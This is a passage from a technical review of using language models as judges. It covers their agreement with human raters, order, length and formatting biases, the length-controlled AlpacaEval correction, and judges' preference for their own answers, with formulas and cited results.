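| Commit message: what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message: why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability of code | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Every original judge falls below the human baseline in every row, although the differences for "why" and readability are too small to be statistically reliable. For readability, the choice of baseline determines whether Mistral Large appears to beat people. It reaches an alpha of 0.28, compared with 0.40 for a person measured in the same way and 0.23 for the usual baseline, which is the agreement between two people's raw ratings.

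The newer models are significantly below the human baseline in all nine rows. Opus 4.8 improves on the original judge in four of them, and the other two models improve on it in two each. This lack of progress is surprising, because these models are far more capable than GPT-4. One possible reason is that He and colleagues reused the prompts from the earlier studies without adapting them, and those studies had chosen their best combinations of prompt and model. A developer who tuned the prompt for a current model might do better.

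Two methods that combine ratings from several AI agents, both using the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, also gave mixed results. One of them, CodeVisionary, roughly matched people on conciseness and readability but scored only 0.02 for the fluency of Java summaries.

### Why judges seem to win on disputed items

An overall alpha mixes clear cases with disputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues separated them in several datasets, including one in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. On that dataset, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, the overall alphas were similar, at 0.72 between the judge's and the people's majority labels and 0.70 between people. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, alpha was 0.83 for the judge and 1.00 for people. On the most disputed 16%, it was 0.37 for the judge and 0.04 for people. The same pattern appeared in ratings of summaries and in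 MT-Bench preferences.

He and colleagues also sorted their items by how much the human raters agreed. Disputed items were rare among the code summaries (all three ratings differed on 3% to 12% of them) but common among the commit messages (ratings differed by at least two points on about half). On the disputed summaries, GPT-4-turbo's alpha for content adequacy was 0.45 in Java and 0.41 in Python, while the human baseline was close to zero in both. Taken at face value, these results mean that the judge is better than people at rating the items people find hard.

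An example shows the problem with that reading. Suppose three people rate a summary 2, 3 and 5. The pooled label is the median, 3, so a judge that gives 3 matches it. But if each person's rating is compared with the median of the other two, the person who gave 2 is 2 points from a median of 4, the person who gave 3 is 0.5 points from 3.5, and the person who gave 5 is 2.5 points from 2.5. The people's average error is 1.67 points, compared with zero for the judge.

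But almost anyone would do better than these three people on this item. A fourth person who gave any score from 2 to 4 would be within a point of the pooled label, and even a program that picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would miss by only 1.2 points on average. The item is in the disputed group because these three ratings happened to lie far apart, perhaps because the summary is ambiguous or one rater made a mistake. Sorting by disagreement therefore guarantees a poor result for the raters who disagreed, but not for a model or person whose score wasn't used in the sorting.

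He and colleagues tested this by holding out one of the three raters and scoring that person as though they were the model. They called a summary disputed if the other two raters differed. For content adequacy, the held-out rater beat the other two by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead over the same two raters on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 in Java and 0.30 in Python. Since this procedure makes even an ordinary person appear superhuman, the judge's lead is not evidence of special skill.

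Each commit message had six ratings, so the researchers could run a cleaner check by using three raters to decide which messages were disputed and the other three to supply the scores for comparison. On disputed "why" ratings, GPT-4 had seemed to lead by 0.24 when they compared its agreement with the pooled label to people's agreement with each other. The lead fell to 0.06 when they measured a held-out person against the pooled label too, and to 0.03 when they separated the two groups of raters. GPT-4 kept a small, statistically significant lead of 0.07 when they compared it with individual raters instead of the median, but that comparison did not separate the groups.

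Selection also inflates human agreement on clear cases, because a group containing only items on which everyone agreed has perfect agreement by construction. When He and colleagues let the other five raters define the unanimous commit messages, the held-out person's alpha fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 still scored significantly below both figures, so the sorting does not explain its shortfall on clear cases.

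The newer models' results on the unanimous "why" ratings look alarming, with alphas of −0.03 for Opus 4.8 and 0.04 for GPT-5.5. He and colleagues put these down to scores that hardly vary, the same problem as in the example with nineteen 5s. They propose a different measure, Human-Ceiling Agreement, which works with distances between individual scores and needs no pooled label:

$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i (R_i - J_i)}{\sum_i w_i (R_i - H_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\; R_i - H_i)$$

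For each item $i$, $H_i$ is the average distance between two people's scores, $J_i$ is the average distance between the judge's score and the people's, and $R_i$ is the same distance for a random scorer that uses each score as often as people do. A judge no better than the random scorer gets 0, and one as close to people as they are to each other gets 1. The weight $w_i$ is zero for items on which people agree no better than chance. For example, the ratings 2, 3 and 5 give an $H_i$ of 2. If all five scores are equally common, $R_i$ is about 1.53, which is smaller than $H_i$, so the item gets zero weight.

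On this measure the judges look better for commit messages. Opus 4.8 reaches 0.79 for "what" and 0.76 for "why", and GPT-4 reaches 0.75 and 0.87. But all three newer models score below zero for the conciseness of Java summaries, worse than the random scorer.

The study covers only software texts, with three to nine raters per item, and a model's ability to judge whether a code summary is concise may not carry over to judging advice about sleep. Its criticism of the usual comparison applies more widely, because the arithmetic of 2, 3 and 5 is the same for any kind of text. He and colleagues advise developers to limit claims that a judge can replace people to the tasks and levels of consensus where they have shown it, and to keep disputed items for human review.

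### Evidence in the judges' favour

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, reached a more favourable result with 54 model judges and 1,994 answers from question-answering systems. Three trained annotators and every judge compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it no credit, partial credit or full credit. Han and colleagues first dropped the 18 judges whose scores correlated with the average human score at less than 0.80. For the rest, they calculated the average kappa between the judge and each annotator, and placed it within the range of kappas between people:

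$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{people}}}{\sigma_{\text{people}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between annotators. Twenty-three judges, including GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, were within one standard deviation of the human mean. Another four agreed with people more closely than people agreed with each other. Han and colleagues call these four "super-consistent" and leave open whether such judges are more reliable than people or oversimplify hard cases.

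This comparison measures judges and people against the same individual raters, so it avoids the fault that He and colleagues criticise. Its main weakness is that the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators. Tightening the limit to half a standard deviation reduces the number of human-like judges from 23 to 12. The annotators were also checking answers against a reference, which left little room for taste, so their average kappa was 0.801, far above anything on MT-Bench. The result is good evidence that models can take over that kind of checking, but it is little evidence of how well they grade helpfulness or style.

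Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a developer who needs one more rater should use a model or hire a person. Their test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both. The model wins against person $j$ if

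$$\rho_j^{\text{model}} > \rho_j^{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

by a statistically significant margin, where each $\rho$ is the share of items on which that side is at least as close as the other. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for online crowd workers. A model that wins against at least half of the people passes.

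They tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. Without examples in the prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings. When SummEval's qualities are taken separately, however, five of the six models passed on coherence and three on relevance, but none passed on fluency.

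The failure on fluency was largely due to harsh scoring. Experts gave 88% of the summaries a 5 for fluency, while GPT-4o gave a 5 to only 3%. With four scored examples added to the prompt, GPT-4o gave a 5 to 58%. With such examples, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed the comparison with people on SummEval as a whole. A developer whose judge fails such a comparison should probably try adding a few scored examples before giving up on the judge.

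Whether a model passes depends heavily on the allowance, $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ was below 0.05, the models failed on almost every dataset, and when it was above 0.3, they passed on almost every one. With an allowance of 0.2, a model can pass even if the person it replaces is closer to the others noticeably more often than the model is. A pass therefore doesn't show that the model is as good as a person, though the trade-off may be sensible for a developer with 10,000 answers to grade.

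A judge can also pass the test without evaluating the text. Experts gave 89% of the SummEval summaries a 5 for consistency, meaning that the summary matched the facts of the article. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass, because it would nearly always tie. Mistral 7B was the only model that passed on consistency. It gave 97% of the summaries a 5, and its scores barely correlated with the experts' (0.10). Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight when one score dominates.

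Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best possible judge on their test always predicts the majority choice when raters choose between labels, and the mean when they give scores. With the six-to-four split on the sleep question, this judge picks the short answer every time, and the results don't show that four readers preferred the long one. That suits a developer who has to choose one answer for everybody, but not one who wants to know how divided the readers are. For ratings that depend on personal perception, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing the whole distribution of a judge's scores with the distribution of people's, so that a judge is marked down for reporting unanimity where readers are split.

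## Biases of order, length and formatting

A biased judge leans consistently in one direction rather than making random errors. A judge that tends to pick whichever answer it sees first is clearly biased, because order should not matter. It is harder to tell whether a preference for longer or formatted answers is a bias, because a reader may have good reasons to want a fuller answer or a numbered list. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 kinds of bias and reports that even strong judges, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remain highly susceptible to several. A judge's preference for its own answers is another well-known bias and needs separate treatment.

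### How a bias reverses a ranking

In a made-up example, System P answers in plain prose and System M uses headings and bullet points. People compare their answers to 1,000 questions and prefer P's answer on 540 and M's on 460.

One judge has no bias but gets one verdict in five wrong at random, whichever system deserved to win. It gives P 80% of the 540 questions P deserved to win and 20% of the 460 it deserved to lose, which makes 432 + 92 = 524 wins. P still comes first, but its lead shrinks from 80 questions to 48.

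A second judge agrees with people except on 100 questions, where P's answer was better but the judge chose M's because of its headings. P gets 440 wins and M gets 560, so the worse system comes first. This judge agrees with people on 90% of questions, compared with 80% for the first judge, but it still gives the wrong ranking because all its mistakes favour M.

More questions would not help, because P would still get about 44% of the wins with 10,000 of them. Running the judge again would not help either, since M's headings are there every time. For example, of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest order bias, even though it gave almost identical verdicts when they repeated the same comparisons (an alpha of 0.992, the highest in the study).

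### When a preference is legitimate

Bullet points might help readers find the steps in an answer. If they do, a judge that picks the bulleted version is choosing what readers want. Evaluators can check this by showing the same pairs of answers to people and to the judge, and comparing how often each picks the formatted one. If both pick it 70% of the time, the judge matches the readers' preference and is not biased. If the judge picks it 95% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time, the judge has a bias of 40 percentage points toward formatting.

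*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) turns this comparison into a formula. Let $Y$ be 1 if people prefer the first answer and 0 if they prefer the second, and let $f(X)$ be the probability that the judge gives to the first answer in pair $X$. For a group of pairs $g$, such as those in which one answer is longer, the bias is

$$\text{bias}_g = \max_{I} \left| \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y - f(X) \mid X \in g,\; f(X) \in I\,\right] \right|$$

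where each $I$ is a band of probabilities, such as 0.7 to 0.8. If the judge gives the longer answer a probability of about 0.75 and people choose it in 60% of those pairs, the gap is 15 points. The formula takes the largest gap over all the bands, because a judge that is too keen on long answers in one band and too cool towards them in another could look unbiased on average.

A gap of this kind does not show what caused it. Longer answers may also contain more jargon, and the judge may be responding to that. To establish the cause, a researcher has to compare two answers that differ in only one feature. A full check also needs human votes on the same pair, and few studies have both.

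### Order

To measure order bias, researchers have the model judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and count how often the winner changes. The texts are the same both times, so a difference in quality cannot explain a reversal.

Norman and colleagues report both this reversal rate and each judge's position preference, measured as the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins that go to the first answer. On MT-Bench, this preference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. It also varied within a model family, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125. The two measures can differ considerably. Minimax M2.7 changed its verdict on 18% of the pairs but hardly favoured either position (0.020), so most of its reversals cancelled out.

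Reversals were more common on JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers. The median rate across judges rose from 9% to 17%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 13% to 38%. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from just under 4% to about 2%. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' private reasoning, so these figures may not apply to judges that reason at length before answering.

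Some reversals are just random error. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) gives a way to recognise those that can't be. Suppose a judge has a stable favourite and picks it with probability $p$ each time, regardless of the order. The chance that two runs give different winners is $2p(1-p)$, which can never exceed 50%. Gemma, one of the judges in the study, reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, so random error of this sort cannot be the whole explanation. Now suppose that a judge ignores the content and picks the first position with probability $q$. After a swap it names a different winner with probability

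$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

A reversal rate of 78.8% corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.88. Below 50%, a developer can't tell a noisy judge from a mildly biased one by the rate alone, and has to check whether the reversals favour one position.

*BayesJudge* (2026) reports such a breakdown for three judges on SummEval, the set of news summaries. The order affected 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons. It chose the second position both times in 794 of them and the first position both times in only one. Of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 142 affected comparisons, 68 favoured the second position and 38 the first. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position in 273 of its 329 affected comparisons. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. That set is small, but it suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model, so developers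 should measure it on their own material.

Measured order bias also depends on the choice of test pairs. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges the same answer in both positions and asked them to choose. None favoured a position by more than 0.04, and Soumik concluded that order bias was negligible. One of the five was Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which Norman and colleagues measured 0.125 on real pairs. A judge can easily recognise two identical texts and call a tie, so this test provides little evidence about order bias between answers that are different but similarly good. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), order bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

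Order can also affect judges that use direct scoring, because a rubric is a list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings made with a fixed rubric order with rankings that balanced several orders. The top-ranked answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study. The paper recommends shuffling the rubric order if the only aim is to improve correlation with human scores.

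The usual remedy in pairwise comparison is to judge each pair in both orders, keep the verdict if it stays the same and record a tie if it changes. A changed verdict can also be a reason to send the case to a person. Soumik tested the tie rule on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. Agreement with people rose from 63.5% to 68.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the other four judges improved by 0.7 to 3.0 points, too little to rule out chance. The same rule lowered agreement for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points, on LLMBar, a set of adversarial pairs in which one answer is clearly better.

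The difference probably comes from the ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, but Gemini 2.5 Flash on its own called only 4% a tie, so the ties added by a rule that raised its share to 13% had a good chance of being right. On LLMBar a tie is always wrong. A developer whose pairs nearly always have a clear winner could instead average the judge's probabilities from the two orders, which gives a tie only when the probabilities cancel exactly.

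A remedy that takes less compute is to make one call per pair and randomise which system comes first. Neither system then gains from the order on average, so the ranking is safe from this bias, but many individual verdicts may still be wrong. Developers who train their own judges can also randomise the order during training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) did this, and its judge stayed consistent when the researchers changed the order. For another trained judge, RRM-7B, changing the order made a difference of 46.2 points on one test set.

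### Length

Soumik tested for length bias by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write longer versions of 50 answers, with more elaboration but no new facts. The shorter answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1.

Norman and colleagues measured length bias in another way. They took the existing MT-Bench pairs and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which led them to suggest that routine validation need no longer give length bias much prominence. Their judges included all five of Soumik's, so the results are easy to compare:

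| Judge | Padded pairs, basic prompt | Padded pairs, step-by-step reasoning | Correlation on MT-Bench pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 0.0035 |

For Llama, +0.44 means that the longer answer won 22 more of the 50 pairs than the shorter one. Yet Llama's correlation on MT-Bench is practically zero.

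Both results can be right, because they measure different things. In a padded pair the content is meant to be the same, so a preference for the longer answer must come from its length or from the wording of the padding. In an existing pair, the answers also differ in other ways. If the longer answers in a dataset also tend to ramble or contain more mistakes, a judge's preference for length and its penalty for mistakes can cancel out. A correlation also fits a straight line to the raw difference in length, so it would largely miss a preference that grows a lot over the first hundred extra words and very little over the next thousand.

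A correlation near zero also means little without the same correlation for human voters. If they tended to prefer the longer answers in those pairs, a judge without that tendency would be biased against length. Norman and colleagues warn that their finding rests on one prompt and one way of measuring length, and that it doesn't show that the problem is solved.

Soumik's test is the better guide to whether length alone can affect a verdict, but it has weaknesses too. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik reasonably scored these pairs by actual length, but the longer text in them is the unpadded original. Claude's −0.12 is a margin of only six pairs, which could be chance. People did not vote on the padded pairs, so we can't tell from the study how much of the preference readers share.

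Some of the preference for longer answers may well be legitimate. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits an answer's win rate into a part that does not depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects how much information the answer contains. In its experiments, length affected the verdict through the amount of information. Soumik checked for this with another 25 pairs, each with a thorough answer of about 485 words and a version cut to about 40% of that length. Each of the five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of cases. So the judges do reward useful detail, but Llama and the two Gemini models also reward padding.

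### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known correction for length. AlpacaEval was a popular ranking of chatbots in which GPT-4 Turbo compared each system's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of its own answers. Its designers had left length uncontrolled because they found that people had a similar preference for longer answers. Once the ranking became a target, however, developers could gain places by making their systems wordier. The paper reports that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers, which is 50% by definition, fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

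They asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. To estimate this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's existing verdicts:

$$\Pr(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left( (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x \right)$$

Here $m$ is the system under test and $b$ is the baseline. The $\theta$ terms represent their general quality, and the last term allows for the difficulty of instruction $x$. $\Delta$ is the difference in length, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\phi$ measures how much length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

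For example, suppose a system has a quality difference of −0.4 and writes answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and $\phi$ is 0.8 (invented figures). Without the last term, the sum is −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21, which gives a win rate of 55%. Removing the length term as well leaves −0.4 and a win rate of 40%, so the system was winning only because its answers were longer.

The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 systems, the increase fell just short of conventional statistical significance. One version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers climbed 20 places.

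A developer can also inflate a system's corrected win rate by cutting its bad answers down to a few characters, because the regression then attributes the losses to length and predicts that the system would do well at full length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ brought it down to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short answers from every system. If a system always writes at length, the data can't show how it would do with short answers. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length still moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

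Prompting has been less successful, and none of the strategies Soumik tested reduced length bias across all the judges. Step-by-step reasoning moved GPT-4o from almost neutral to a clear preference for longer answers, and combining it with a rubric and swapped orders raised Llama's length-bias score to +0.56.

### Formatting

Researchers measure formatting bias by presenting the same content once as plain prose and once in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik did this with 50 answers, showing the judges each pair in both orders. The score works like the one for length, with +1 meaning the judge always picks markdown. It was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. For every judge, this was larger than the order bias Soumik measured. It was also clearly larger than the length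 bias for every judge except Llama, whose two scores were about the same.

Soumik then asked whether readers share the preference. He and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers, with the formatting displayed as a reader would see it. The judges saw the same pairs:

| | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Markdown share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | 57% |
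| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 57% |

Four of the five judges picked markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the human raters did. Llama's gap was the smallest of the four in Soumik's comparison only because it called about a quarter of the pairs ties, while the human raters called none. When Llama did choose, it almost always chose markdown. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, picked markdown exactly as often as the human raters did.

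This is direct but limited evidence of bias. One of the two readers was the author, who knew what the study was testing and could see which version had headings. The two readers agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Soumik puts the uncertainty in the human figure at about 13 points either way. Even at the top of that range, 70%, the human figure would be well below those for the two Gemini models and Claude. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges need to be tested separately.

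The preference also depended on the subject. For mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude always picked markdown (+1.00), while for creative writing their scores were +0.25 and 0.00. Lists and headings are more useful in a worked solution than in a story, so part of the overall preference is probably reasonable. We can't tell how large that part is, because there were only ten questions per subject and we have no human votes broken down by subject.

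Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the formatting score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but both remained strongly biased towards markdown. Soumik also recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging. This removes the effect completely, but it also removes any real help the formatting gave the reader, so it suits a developer who wants to grade the content alone.

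Agreement with people is a poor guide to whether such a remedy has worked. When Soumik combined step-by-step reasoning, a rubric and swapped orders, Claude's agreement on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its formatting bias also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73.

### Confident and elaborate writing

A text still has a style after its markdown is removed. For *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 produce 15 versions of each of 600 research ideas from machine-learning papers. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by making the text wordier, more confident or more visionary. Others changed the substance by removing the supporting detail, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information.

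Sensitivity to style was measured as the average absolute difference between the score for a restyled idea and the score for a neutral paraphrase. For four general-purpose judges it was 0.566 points. Random error also raises an absolute difference, so not all of that figure is bias. Clarity scores moved most, by 1.185 points, but restyling a text can change how clear it is. The shift of 0.702 points in feasibility is more worrying, since bolder wording doesn't make an experiment easier to carry out. Two people who checked a sample of the restyled ideas judged the quality unchanged in about 90% of cases, so a small part of the shift may be legitimate.

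These shifts affected which ideas the judges selected. Restyling changed 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30.

Ji and colleagues also checked whether the judges noticed real differences in substance. Counting ties as failures, the judges scored the better version higher in only 50% of pairs, and in 55% when the weaker version had the more persuasive style. Much of this poor result comes from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The other three judges average 62% and 70%, respectively.

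A judge can also have low style sensitivity simply because it gives everything nearly the same score. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had a sensitivity of just 0.078 when Ji and colleagues gave it background literature from the field. But its scores varied so little that it never scored the better idea in a pair higher. Any test for bias therefore also needs a test of whether the judge can tell good work from bad.

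Telling the judges to allow for style had little effect. Sensitivity went from 0.566 to 0.581, and recognition of the better idea rose from 50% to 55%. Warnings from a small model trained to identify the style and alert the judge to it raised recognition to 76%, and to 90% when the weaker idea had the more persuasive style, but sensitivity fell only to 0.501. When a large general-purpose model without this training wrote the warnings, sensitivity rose to 0.999, apparently because the judges overcorrected and marked down anything that sounded impressive.

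### Correcting a judge with human labels

If a developer has enough human verdicts, software can learn where a judge departs from them and adjust the judge's probabilities afterwards. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* presents a method that does this without a list of suspected biases. It converts each pair of answers into numbers that represent how they differ, then searches for groups of pairs in which the judge is consistently overconfident or underconfident.

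The researchers tested the new method on five sets of comparisons, with Meta's open model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. The median reduction in error was about 64% for order and 60% for length. For the other methods, which included averaging both orders and the length regression of Dubois and colleagues, the reductions were at most 36% and 22%. The new method has an advantage over most of these because it learns from human labels, but it also did better than simpler corrections that used the same labels. The judge's accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average.

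When the researchers also gave the software a known source of bias, namely which answer was longer, the remaining length error fell by about another third. The results depended heavily on the amount of data. The remaining order error was 2.8% on the largest set, which had 73,900 comparisons, and 13.4% on MT-Bench, which had 709. A developer with a few hundred human verdicts should therefore expect a much rougher correction.

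## Bias towards a judge's own answers

A developer's most capable model is an obvious choice of judge, but it may also be one of the systems under test. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality deserves. An answer counts as the judge's own if the same model generated it in a separate call, even if the judge does not recognise it.

Suppose a model compares its own answers to 100 questions about sleep with a rival's and picks its own 70 times. There are four possible reasons:

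- Its answers are better.
- It can't tell which answer is better in some pairs, and some of its mistakes happen to favour its own.
- It favours familiar text, meaning text whose next word it finds easy to predict. A model's own writing is usually familiar in this sense.
- It recognises its own writing, or a label names the author, and this changes its verdict.

A developer could separate self-preference from ordinary mistakes by replacing the judge's answers with another model's. In an invented example, a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions. Human readers prefer the judge's answers on 60 questions, and the judge agrees on 54 of them. Readers prefer the rival's answers on the other 40, but the judge picks its own on 16 of them. The developer then replaces the judge's answers to those 40 questions with a third model's, which readers also ranked below the rival's.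 The judge picks the substitute 13 times. It can't be favouring itself here, so about 13 of the 16 wrong choices look like ordinary mistakes, and self-preference might explain the other three.

Next, the developer has someone reword the judge's answers without changing their content. If the extra preference disappears, the wording caused it, either because it was familiar to the judge or because the judge recognized it as its own. Finally, the developer restores the original wording but labels it as the rival's. The text is as predictable as before, so any change in the verdict must come from the label.

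### The first evidence

After researchers noticed self-preference in chatbot benchmarks, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* whether it depends on a model recognising its own text. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 summarise news articles from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, then judge the summaries in pairs.

If two judges are unbiased and agree about quality, the rates at which they prefer their own summaries to each other's should add up to 100%. For example, if GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own 40% of the time. For every pair of models, the total was more than 100%. That looks like self-preference, but error could also produce it. If GPT-3.5 guessed in this example, it would pick its own summaries 50% of the time, and the total would be 110%.

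GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and the other models 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. The better a version of a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. They also swapped the source labels on the summaries. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary that carried their own label. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either collection.

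### Separating bias from quality

A judge's raw win rate for its own answers reflects both its bias and the quality of those answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight current models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, and Qwen 3.8 27B did so in 18.8%. But the judges as a group also ranked Opus's answers highest and Qwen's lowest.

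The researchers therefore compared the ranks that different judges gave to the same answer:

$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

Here $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, and 1 is the best rank. If the seven outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, $D$ is 2. The average $D$ was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a rubric, the average was almost the same, at 1.26.

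About an eighth of that 1.22 average comes from the outside judges' own bias, because a judge that moves its own answer up the list pushes down answers from its eight competitors. The formula also doesn't remove differences of taste. A judge that values brevity and writes briefly will rank its own answers higher than other judges do, even if it never recognises them. The physicians' review is incomplete, so we don't yet know whether people would agree more with a judge's ranking of its own answers or with the outside judges' rankings.

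A judge's bias towards its own answers can show up in ranks even when it doesn't show up in scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen when a judge is harsh on its own answers but harsher on other models' answers.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use independent reference judges instead. They subtract the win rate these judges give a model from the win rate the model gives itself:

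$$\text{bias} = w_{\text{own judge}} - w_{\text{reference judges}}$$

Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, judged by the combined verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while the three reference judges gave them 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so a comparison of Qwen's and Llama's verdicts alone would have suggested self-preference.

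The correction assumes that the reference judges' biases are small or cancel out. If all three score answers with headings higher, and so does the judge under test, the subtraction counts that shared preference as quality and hides the bias. The human check covered only 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The overall win rates were close, at 66% from the reference judges and 63% from people, but the judges and people agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs. A measured bias of two or three points is therefore weak evidence of bias.

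A large measured bias may not be self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues report a bias of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model. If such a model's answers deserved to win 8% of the time and it judged by guessing, it would pick its own answers 50% of the time. Its measured bias would then be 42 points, even though it had no preference for its own work.

Tasks with answer keys don't need reference judges. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, studied mathematics, factual questions and programming, including cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still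 chose its own in 86% of cases.

### A control for ordinary mistakes

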